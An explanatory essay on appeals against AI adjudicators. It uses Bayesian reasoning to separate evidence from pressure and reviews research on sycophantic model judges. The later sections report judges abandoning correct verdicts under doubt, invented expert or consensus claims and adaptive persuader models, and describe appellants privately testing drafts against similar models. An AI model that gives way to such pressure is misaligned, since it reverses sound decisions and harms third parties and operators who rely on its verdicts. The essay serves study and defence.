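# Appeals against AI decisions: how to let evidence change the outcome and keep pressure from doing so

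## What AI adjudicators and appeals are

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a case about a particular person under stated rules, or drafts the decision for a human to approve. Such systems now remove posts from social networks, mark exams, assess insurance claims and draft awards in commercial disputes. An appeal is an affected person's request that a reviewer, sometimes another piece of software, look at the decision again and change it.

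In the second week of November 2023, for example, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show people killed and injured by a strike at or close to Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, automatically removed it under a rule against violent and graphic content, using a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. The user appealed. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, says that Meta's systems automatically rejected the appeal too, because the classifiers gave the video a high score for breaking the rule. Both steps happened "without any human review", in the Board's words as quoted in JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023). Meta concluded only after the Board picked the case that it could not tell whether the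 video showed visible internal organs, which the rule forbade, and then restored it behind a warning screen.

An answer based on a score of this kind would be the same whatever the user wrote in the appeal, because the score depends on the post. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read what an appellant writes and respond to it, and they are now taking over much of this work. By June 2026 they had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, as Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, citing the *Financial Times*.

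Other fields have moved more slowly. Texas has used computers to score most written answers in its state school tests since the 2023–24 school year, with people scoring a share of them. Insurers use software to sort and assess claims, and patients have sued the American health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna, alleging that algorithms drove the denial of their claims. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decider settle it. The American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes without hearings in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Gorer (2026) explains in *AI Arbitration* that the system summarises the case and drafts an award, which then goes to review.

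How well the new systems perform is not settled. Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a bad decision fixed. These claims are compatible, because an average error rate describes first decisions, and a system can make fewer mistakes than its predecessor but be worse at correcting them.

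### Evidence and pressure

Decisions on appeal should change in response to evidence, which is anything in the appeal that is more likely to be there if the initial decision (the one under challenge) was wrong than if it was right. A new document can be evidence, such as a bank record of the missing payment when an insurer has refused a claim because the policy had lapsed. An argument can also be evidence if it exposes a real mistake. In October 2020 a classifier removed a Brazilian user's Instagram photographs of breast cancer symptoms as nudity, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* reports that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese, at the top of the image. An appeal that pointed to those words and to the exception should have won, even though it would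 have added no new facts.

Pressure means the features of an appeal that carry little or no information about whether the decision was wrong. An exam candidate applies pressure by sending the same complaint for the fifth time, and a policyholder does so by mentioning a law degree and twenty years as a customer. Anger, flattery and polished writing are also forms of pressure.

In practice, evidence and pressure come mixed, and a single message can combine several kinds of pressure. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 test messages designed to draw undue agreement out of a language model. They assigned each message one of seven tactics, including flattery, hostility, persistence and social authority. Two other models then checked the messages without seeing the labels. Both found the assigned tactic in 76% of the messages,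 but they agreed that it was the dominant one in only 23%. A reviewer also cannot separate evidence from pressure by wording alone. "I am a cardiologist" is pressure in a dispute over a deleted holiday photo, but it may be evidence in a dispute over whether a heart operation was necessary, provided that someone can check it.

### Two ways for an appeal to fail

An appeal process can leave a wrong decision in place even when the appellant has good evidence. This happened with the breast cancer post, and the delay alone did damage because Facebook restored the pictures in December 2020, long after the October awareness campaign they belonged to had ended. A wrong decision to leave content up can also survive an appeal. In another case before the Oversight Board, Meta had left an explicit image up on Instagram and automatically closed the appeal of the user who wanted it removed. Meta conceded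 the mistake once the Board took the case.

The opposite failure is to give up a correct decision under pressure. Suppose an examiner correctly gives an essay 52 marks, and the candidate writes in four times, more angrily each time, until somebody raises the mark to 60. People notice this failure less because the one person who knows about it has no reason to complain. It harms people outside the conversation, such as candidates who accepted their marks, the target of an abusive post that goes back up, or the other side in a commercial dispute.

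Fixing one failure tends to worsen the other, because the reviewer has only the file and the appeal to go on, and some unjustified appeals look stronger than some justified ones. Suppose 100 people appeal, 20 of them against decisions that really were wrong. The reviewer rates each appeal's strength from 0 to 10 and reverses the decision if the rating meets a set threshold. With a threshold of 7, 10 of the 20 justified appeals succeed, as do 6 of the 80 unjustified ones. Somebody then complains that the process ignores appeals, and the threshold is lowered to 5. Now 16 justified appeals and 24 unjustified ones succeed, so the change corrects 6 more wrong decisions but also reverses 18 more sound ones.

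Telling a model to stand firm or to keep an open mind in effect moves that line. To reduce both failures at once, the model has to rate justified appeals higher and unjustified ones lower, which requires it to respond more to evidence and less to pressure.

Measuring only one kind of failure can hide the other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected, from inappropriate pushback, where it strongly challenges a valid claim. Their headline rate counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that challenged every claim would score a perfect zero but be useless for appeals.

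### Why a language model may side with the appellant

A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. It writes an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, which makes it good at continuing text but not reliably helpful or polite. They then commonly train it further on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

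Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, lay out how this works. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. In the usual version, equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case the outcome is

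$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes.

If the reward model scores agreeable answers even slightly higher, this formula makes them more common. For example, if the original model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and agreement scores one point more than correction, the trained model agrees 54% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 76% with $\beta = 2$. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, those figures would be about 3% and 7%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the effect nearly vanishes when the original model is confident of its own answer regardless of what the user thinks. This helps appeals only to a limited extent, because many presumably concern borderline cases,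 where a model has the least reason to be confident.

It is less clear that people favour agreeable answers than the standard account suggests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives that account, saying that human raters may systematically prefer answers that affirm their own views, so that agreement becomes statistically linked with quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three public collections of human choices. The effect was strongest in the collection that the AI company Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, where the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%, close to no effect. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right and agreement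 was the proper response.

There were exceptions. When users of the public website Chatbot Arena made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that even when a collection is full of valid claims, and agreement is rewarded for good reasons, the model may still learn a broader association between agreeing and being rewarded. Human preferences therefore seem to be a real but inconsistent cause, and much depends on how strongly later training amplifies a small preference for agreement.

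The resulting fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. Researchers use the word loosely. Some also apply it to flattery and excessive sympathy when nobody has got a fact wrong. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that two researchers replaced it with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. The narrow sense matters most for appeals, because the model is usually talking to the appellant, who wants a particular answer.

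A model judge is a language model asked for a verdict on a case, a text or an answer. Not every model judge is an AI adjudicator. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one to grade other models' replies, and its verdicts matched the human majority on 275 of 299 test items, but nobody's post or exam mark depended on them. The classifier in the Al-Shifa case was an AI adjudicator but not a model judge, while the language models that now handle Meta's review requests are both.

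### What is new when the decider is a model

Human institutions face the same two failures. A teacher may raise the mark of a pupil who keeps coming back, and a complaints office may send everyone the same refusal. Courts and exam boards responded with rules on who may appeal, by what date and on what grounds. AI models can also learn these failures from people. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers tended to give way to persistent users or dismiss appeals out of hand, the models may have learned to do the same.

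A model can decide the same case repeatedly at little cost. An operator can submit a case a hundred times, varying the appellant's tone but not the facts, and count how often the outcome changes. Nobody can run that test on a human judge, because the judge would remember the case. But repetition also helps the appellant. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly reversing a sound decision at each hearing, and the hearings are independent, an appellant who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrongful reversal.

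People can also challenge a model at any hour. The support assistant that Meta (2026) launched on Facebook and Instagram runs around the clock, typically responds in under five seconds, and is meant to make it easier for users to see why a post was removed and how to appeal. Appellants who persisted used to have to wait on hold or in a queue, which discouraged people with weak cases but also many with strong ones.

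Appellants can also have other models write their appeals. A well-organised letter that cites the right clause used to take skill, effort or a lawyer's fee. A chatbot can now write one in seconds, whether or not the claim is good. This helps people who have a sound case but write badly, but it also means that reviewers can no longer infer anything about an appellant from good writing. An appellant with access to the model that will judge the appeal, or to a similar one, can also test twenty drafts in private and file the one that works.

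## How far an appeal should move a decision

A reviewer starts with some confidence in the initial decision and has to work out how much the appeal should change it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for taking in new information, gives an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of attempts to apply probability to trials, sets out a version that uses odds. For an appeal with content $A$ it reads

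$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid A)}{P(\text{right} \mid A)}}_{\text{new odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}}_{\text{old odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(A \mid \text{wrong})}{P(A \mid \text{right})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

where "wrong" and "right" refer to the initial decision and the bar means "given".

The old odds are the reviewer's view before reading the appeal. If a removal is 80% likely to be right, the odds that it was wrong are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio compares how likely the appeal's content would be if the decision was wrong with how likely it would be if the decision was right. A ratio above 1 favours the appellant, one below 1 favours the decision, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. Legal scholars commonly use the same ratio to measure the relevance of evidence in court, following *Modeling Relevance* (Lempert, 1977). In these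 terms, evidence is content with a ratio clearly above 1, and pressure is content with a ratio close to 1.

Suppose a platform removes a shop's post for advertising counterfeit trainers, and the removal is 80% likely to be right. The shop appeals and attaches an invoice from the manufacturer. If 60% of genuine sellers would send such an invoice, but only 5% of counterfeiters would (by forging one, say), then a genuine seller is 12 times as likely as a counterfeiter to send one. This multiplies the odds that the removal was wrong by 12, from 1:4 to 12:4, so the removal is now only 25% likely to be right.

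Anger changes the odds much less. If 36% of genuine sellers and 30% of counterfeiters write an angry message, the ratio is 1.2, and the removal is still 77% likely to be right based on the anger alone.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. If forgery becomes easier and 30% of counterfeiters can produce a convincing invoice, the invoice's ratio drops from 12 to 2, and the removal is still 67% likely to be right. If the ratio stays at 12 but the removal started out 95% likely to be right, the invoice lowers that to 61%. The starting figure should also come from appealed decisions rather than all decisions, since people with good grounds are presumably more likely to appeal.

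Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. On the original figures, 40% of genuine sellers and 95% of counterfeiters would send no invoice, so the ratio for a missing invoice is about 0.42, and the removal is then about 90% likely to be right. This inference is fair only if the platform asked for an invoice and genuine sellers can usually get one.

### Why repetition should add almost nothing

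Suppose the shop sends its angry message ten times. A reviewer who multiplied the odds that the removal was wrong by 1.2 for each copy would multiply them by about 6.2 in total, and would conclude that the removal was only 39% likely to be right. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the shop would win its appeal by sending the same message nine more times.

The copies should not be treated as independent. Multiplying their ratios works only if, once we know whether the decision was right, receiving one message doesn't change the probability of receiving the next. But a person who has written one angry message is likely to write another whether or not the decision was right, so the second has a ratio close to 1 once the reviewer has seen the first.

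Courts have also made this mistake. At Sally Clark's trial for the murder of her two infant sons, a paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, and squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million for two. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to such deaths, which would make a second more likely after a first. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court eventually reversed the conviction.

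Messages can also partly overlap, as when three customers of the same shop write in its support. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for estimates with normally distributed errors, in which $k$ sources whose errors have correlation $\rho$ count as $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. Ten perfect copies ($\rho = 1$) count as one source. At $\rho = 0.5$, ten sources count as 1.8, and adding more never raises the total above two. Appeals are not normally distributed estimates, so the formula is only a rough guide.

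Shao and colleagues tested one remedy, telling the model to count each source once, on puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports. Every report was 65% reliable, and the prompt disclosed how far reports from one source depended on each other. Counting each source once gave the exact answer when the reports were pure copies, but discarded good evidence when they erred independently. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles with independent reports, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when reports were independent, but better when they were copies. So an instruction to ignore repeats suits one person resending a complaint, but could do harm when several people each report what they saw.

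Some models already discount plain repetition. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models short scenarios with conflicting reports. Repeating one report shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, by 2.0 percentage points. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same report shifted them by 5.7 points, and adding one who had a separate observation to report shifted them by 58.7. That is roughly the right pattern, although nobody in these scenarios was angry or had a stake in the answer.

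### How sure the reviewer must be

A probability does not settle the decision, because the two possible mistakes may do different amounts of harm. Let $p$ be the chance that the initial decision was wrong, $C_1$ the cost of a wrongful reversal, and $C_2$ the cost of wrongly letting the decision stand. Reversing does harm only if the decision was right, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_1$. Letting the decision stand does harm only if it was wrong, so its expected cost is $pC_2$. The reviewer should reverse when

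$$(1-p)\,C_1 < p\,C_2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}.$$

*The Uncertainty of Proof* gives the same derivation for juries, citing a 1968 article by the legal scholar John Kaplan. The threshold depends on how bad it is to convict an innocent person compared with acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%.

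If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. The shop's appeal then succeeds with the invoice, when the removal is 75% likely to be wrong, but not with the angry message, when the figure is 23%. If the platform thinks that restoring a counterfeit advert is four times as harmful as suppressing a genuine one, the threshold is 80% and the appeal narrowly fails even with the invoice. For the breast cancer photographs that Facebook removed as nudity, one could argue that wrongly restoring a picture is half as harmful as wrongly suppressing health information, which would make the threshold 33%.

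Under this rule, an appeal should change the decision only if its likelihood ratio exceeds $C_1/C_2$ times the old odds that the decision was right. With equal costs, the ratio must be above 4 for a decision that is 80% likely to be right, and above 19 for one that is 95% likely to be right. Kaplow (2013) applies such tests to law and traces the idea of comparing the ratio with a critical value to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson in 1933.

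$C_1$ often falls on people outside the conversation, so if a model estimates both costs while talking to the appellant, the appellant will mostly give it information about $C_2$. This is a reason for the operator to set both costs beforehand. The formula assumes that the reviewer must choose immediately, but when $p$ is near the threshold, asking for one more document may be better than either choice.

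A deeper objection is that a high probability may not justify a decision against a particular person. In the example, the 80% might come entirely from what other shops did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over verdicts based on statistics alone, and cites the legal scholar Stein's argument that evidence must both support a high probability and survive scrutiny of the individual case. For appeals, this would mean a reviewer may use the old odds to decide how closely to look, but should be able to point to something in the file when rejecting the appeal. That seems right to the extent that the operator has the resources to do it.

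### Hard cases between evidence and pressure

Whether a plea of hardship is evidence or pressure depends on the rules. Suppose a student appeals against a penalty for late work and writes that her father was in hospital that week. If the rules excuse lateness in a family emergency, this fact decides the case, and a letter from the hospital could have a very high ratio. If she says the same thing to contest the mark for a faulty proof, the ratio is 1. US evidence law similarly counts evidence as relevant if it makes a fact "of consequence" to the case more or less probable.

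Hardship can also affect the decision by raising $C_2$. Wrongly suspending an account does more harm when the owner depends on it for income, which lowers the threshold for reversal without making the suspension any more likely to be wrong. But if reviewers raised $C_2$ in response to unchecked pleas, people could improve their chances by pleading harder. It is probably better to set $C_2$ by type of case, for example higher for all business accounts.

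Persistence may be weak evidence of sincerity, because people who know they broke the rule have less reason to keep writing. If 30% of appellants with wrong decisions write a second time and 20% of the others do, a second message has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and lowers the probability that the removal was right from 80% to 73%. Further messages should add very little. Sincere people can be mistaken about the rule, and the ratio could even be below 1 if people with a good document send it once while people without one keep complaining. An operator can estimate the ratio by having experts carefully re-decide a sample of cases and checking how often persistent appellants were right. The ratio will probably change as writing again gets easier.

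Bayes' theorem doesn't easily handle an appeal that makes an argument without new facts, because it assumes the reviewer has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the file and the rules (philosophers call this logical omniscience). Real reviewers miss things, as Facebook's classifier missed the words on the breast cancer photographs. If the reviewer checks the argument against the file and the rules and it holds up, the decision was almost certainly wrong. Before that check, the argument is much weaker evidence, since a fluent writer can make a bad one sound similar. The reviewer should therefore respond to the result of the check and give little weight to how convincing the appeal sounds.

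### Counting corrections and corruptions

To judge a whole appeal process, we need to measure its effects on right and wrong decisions separately. The correction rate is the share of wrong initial decisions that appeals correct, and the corruption rate is the share of right ones that appeals make wrong. The reversal rate is the share of all decided appeals that change the initial decision, whether or not the change is correct.

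Suppose 1,000 people appeal, 300 of them against wrong decisions. With a correction rate of 80% and a corruption rate of 10%, the process fixes 240 of the wrong decisions and spoils 70 of the 700 right ones. That leaves 60 + 70 = 130 errors, down from 300. If the corruption rate is 50%, the process spoils 350 and errors rise to 410. The process breaks even at a corruption rate of 240/700, or about 34%, where it spoils as many decisions as it fixes.

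| Correction rate | Corruption rate | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors afterwards | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 240 | 70 | 130 | 31% |
| 80% | 34% | 240 | 238 | 298 | 48% |
| 80% | 50% | 240 | 350 | 410 | 59% |
| 31% | 31% | 93 | 217 | 424 | 31% |

The process in the last row ignores the appeals and reverses 31% of decisions at random. It has the same reversal rate as the best process in the table but leaves more than three times as many errors. A reversal rate by itself is therefore a poor measure of quality.

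Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the general condition for any step that revises earlier answers. If a share $s$ of the initial decisions is right, errors fall only when

$$\text{correction rate} > \frac{s}{1-s} \times \text{corruption rate}.$$

The multiplier is 3 when 75% of initial decisions are right and 19 when 95% are, so the more accurate the initial decisions, the harder it should be to persuade a reviewer to reverse them. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 initial decisions are wrong, and the process still corrects 80% of wrong decisions and reverses 10% of right ones. It then fixes 40 decisions and spoils 95, so errors rise from 50 to 105. The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrongful reversal is twice as bad as a wrongly upheld decision, the break-even corruption rate in the original example drops from 34% to 17%.

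Overall accuracy may not show how often a model fixes its wrong answers or how often it spoils its right ones. Reitich reanalyses published results for GPT-4, whose score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. GPT-4 may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen. In Reitich's own tests on 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 read a worked solution by another model, Mistral, and then solved each problem again. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones.

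Other measurements are more encouraging. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two methods of self-correction with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. The first method corrected 40.8% of wrong answers but made 7.5% of right answers wrong. The second corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. By Reitich's condition, the first method would stop helping once more than about 84% of the initial answers were right, and the second once more than about 91% were. No appellant was pushing for a particular answer in these tests, so real appeals could well make a larger share of right answers wrong.

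### How language models compare with the standard

Since 2025, several groups have compared how models update their beliefs with what Bayes' theorem requires. Overall, large models follow the theorem roughly but not reliably. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that these models respond more to stronger evidence, as they should, but deviate from Bayesian updating in predictable ways, even when the prompt tells them to follow it.

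In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy against this standard. They asked six models, most of them small, to judge things like how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. Each model gave its starting probability and said how likely a new piece of evidence would be if the outcome was true and if it was false. The researchers computed the new probability these answers implied and compared it with the one the model stated. This tests whether a model is consistent with itself, so it works even where nobody knows the right answer, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

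They then added an opinion to the prompt, attributed to either a third party or the user. All six models moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. If the paper's logarithms are natural, the change of speaker alone had the effect of a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 in the smallest Llama model. The effect on overall error was small and went in both directions. When a model had already moved too far, the user's opinion necessarily increased the error. When it had moved too little, the user's opinion usually brought it closer to the consistent answer, but only because the opinion was the user's. A model that updates too little on evidence but defers to its user could therefore look well calibrated on average.

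Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar pair of opposing faults. They had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice from another model with a stated accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as an ideal Bayesian would, but to supporting advice only about 1.1 times as strongly. Advice with a stated accuracy of 50% is a coin toss, with a ratio of exactly 1, yet when such advice opposed Gemma's choice, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect, raising its confidence by about 21 percentage points with no new information. In an appeal, this would mean counting the initial decision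 as evidence for itself.

One possible reason models overreact to appeals is that they give too little weight to what they already believe. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, model this by raising the prior odds to a power, which would be 1 for an ideal reasoner. On arithmetic problems, they measured values between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. If such a model started with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a removal, its confidence would fall from 80% to somewhere between 57% and 71% before the content of the appeal had any effect. This is only an illustration, since arithmetic is very different from content moderation. Discounting its own view can also be sensible for a model that is overconfident.

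A model can score low on sycophancy and still weigh evidence badly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy means giving a user's claim more weight than its support warrants, and that we should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. On that view, a reviewer who accepts an excellent forgery has made a mistake but has not been sycophantic. They tested how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from the user and when it came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27% of the trustworthy source's suggestions, against 98% for Sonnet, even though half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. An appeal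 reviewer needs a large gap between the two rates, and Opus's gap was only 6 points.

A model can also recognise good evidence and fail to use it. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified which of two sources had the better track record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the track records did not change which source it sided with. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always switched sides when the records were swapped. In logic puzzles, Kawada and Kellis found that models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it later adopted that answer in 93% to 100% of cases. Asking a model judge whether a document matters is therefore a poor test of whether the document will affect its verdict. A better test is to add or remove the document and see whether the verdict changes.

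## What model judges do when their decision is challenged

In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues had ten language models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer with a line such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) traced part of this behaviour to human preference data, though the data also rewarded truthful answers.

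The question "Are you sure?" contains no argument, so it gives a model little reason to change its answer. Most appeals do include an argument, and later researchers have given models objections that vary in content, tone and length.

### The same objection in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model treats an objection differently when it comes from the user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they selected questions that another model had answered differently and used the other model's written reasoning as the objection. The first model had been right on about half of these questions. Where it had been wrong, the objection always argued for the right answer.

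Each model met the same objection in two settings. In the first, the objection arrived as the user's next message and the model had to give a final answer. In the second, the model saw the question, its original answer and the objection together in a single prompt, and had to pick the more accurate answer. Kim and Khashabi counted how often the model adopted the objection's answer, separately for questions it had first got right and wrong. These two figures are the corruption rate and the correction rate. (Kim and Khashabi themselves use "correction rate" for the difference between them.)

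On average, the models adopted the objection 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time when it was shown side by side with the original answer. The gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 86.0% against 56.5%. Only GPT-4o mini adopted the objection more often in the side-by-side setting.

They then varied how much reasoning the follow-up contained, keeping the tone formal. The models adopted the objection 56.1% of the time when it included the full reasoning, 43.3% when half the reasoning was cut, and 24.1% when it gave only the answer. Extra reasoning also made wrong objections more successful. The models did respond somewhat to quality. Another model scored each argument in 319 pairs on a scale of 25 points, and successful objections averaged 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning, while unsuccessful ones averaged 2.6 points lower.

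The final test used casual messages of the kind that users write. The most persuasive was the flat assertion "The answer should be C", which succeeded 84.5% of the time. The formal version that gave only the answer succeeded 24.1% of the time, though it contained the same information. A model might reasonably read the flat assertion as coming from somebody with the answer key, in which case giving way would be sensible. But an appellant, who has no answer key, can make the same kind of assertion.

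| Form of the objection | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% | 64% |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 59% |
| Follow-up, half the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 60% |
| Follow-up, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 60% |
| Casual remark on where the two arguments part | 58.8% | 38.1% | 61% |
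| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 55% |

The last column applies the condition from the previous section. Each form of objection reduces errors only if the share of first answers that were right is below the figure shown. About half of the first answers in the experiment were right, and all seven forms reduced errors. If 80% had been right, all seven would have increased errors.

The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in every row, so correctness had some effect on their decisions. Much of the difference between the rows seems to come from how readily the models switched, rather than how well they told good objections from bad. In the side-by-side setting, they abandoned right answers 14 points less often than in the follow-up, but also corrected wrong ones 11 points less often, a net gain of only about 3 points. Kim and Khashabi still found the side-by-side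 setting the best way to correct a model. Their questions had clear right answers, and their models are now old.

Small changes in what a judge has to decide can change its verdict even before anybody objects. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) asked five small models whether a statement was correct and, separately, whether a speaker who had made it was correct. When asked about the speaker, GPT-4o mini accepted more true claims (75% instead of 60%) but rejected fewer false ones (67% instead of 80%). Llama 3.1 8B shifted slightly the other way. A reviewer that has to decide whether the appellant is right could therefore reach different verdicts from one that has to decide whether the post broke the rule. When a model answered correctly, Rabbani and colleagues then told it that its answer was incorrect, without giving a reason. Accuracy fell substantially in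 all five models, and to 0.1% for Llama 3.1 8B on true statements.

### From mild doubt to an adaptive persuader

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, is the broadest test of model judges, and it gives an automated moderation appeal as an example of where such a test would matter. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks. The models judged whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a text was toxic, whether a machine had written a text, and whether a reply to a political prompt hedged or refused. Every task came in two versions, one with a two-way verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" and one with a five-point scale. The researchers counted how often each model changed its first verdict, including changes on the five-point scale only if they were at least two points.

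They began with variations that should make no difference. They repeated the request ten times, added a random string of characters to it, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts.

The researchers then applied six kinds of pressure, in separate conversations of up to ten turns:

1. Mild doubt: the user asks whether the judge is sure and tells it to reconsider.
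2. Counterargument: the user disagrees and gives an argument that another model wrote in advance.
3. Expert: the user attributes such an argument to an expert with 15 years of experience.
4. Consensus: the user reports that three independent reviewers all disagreed, and gives an argument from each.
5. Mixture: the user cycles through the first four in random order.
6. Adaptive persuader: another language model reads the conversation so far and writes each new message to attack the judge's latest reasoning.

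The expert and the reviewers were invented. The table gives the average share of verdicts that had changed after one turn and after ten.

| Pressure | Two-way, 1 turn | Two-way, 10 turns | Five-point, 1 turn | Five-point, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
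| Mixture | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, with 25% to 71% of verdicts changed under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% under the adaptive persuader. Both are ranges across tasks, averaged over the nine judges. The first range matches the results for claimed consensus on two-way verdicts, but some gentler challenges on the five-point scale changed as few as 2% of verdicts on average. According to an appendix, the second range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models changed it. A single persuader seems to have succeeded about half the time. For appeals, the second range is relevant to someone who can try three chatbots and use whichever one works.

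Claimed consensus was the most effective script, and it worked better alone than as part of the mixture. The message also contained three arguments instead of one, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the number of reviewers. If three independent reviewers really had disagreed, that would be good evidence, but the judges gave too much weight to a report they could not check.

Repeating a single script had most of its effect within the first couple of turns. That is roughly how a reviewer should respond to repetition, although ideally the later turns would have no effect. The adaptive persuader kept gaining until the end, presumably because it kept finding new things to say. Its success also depended on which model was judging. As the persuader, Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70% of its own verdicts but only 47% of those by other companies' models. Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19% of its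 own.

Two-way verdicts tended to change at once or not at all, while scores on the five-point scale drifted over several turns. The two-point rule explains some of this, since a five-point score can move by one point without counting as a change. An operator who tested a five-point judge by expressing doubt only once would see almost no changes and could wrongly conclude that it was steady.

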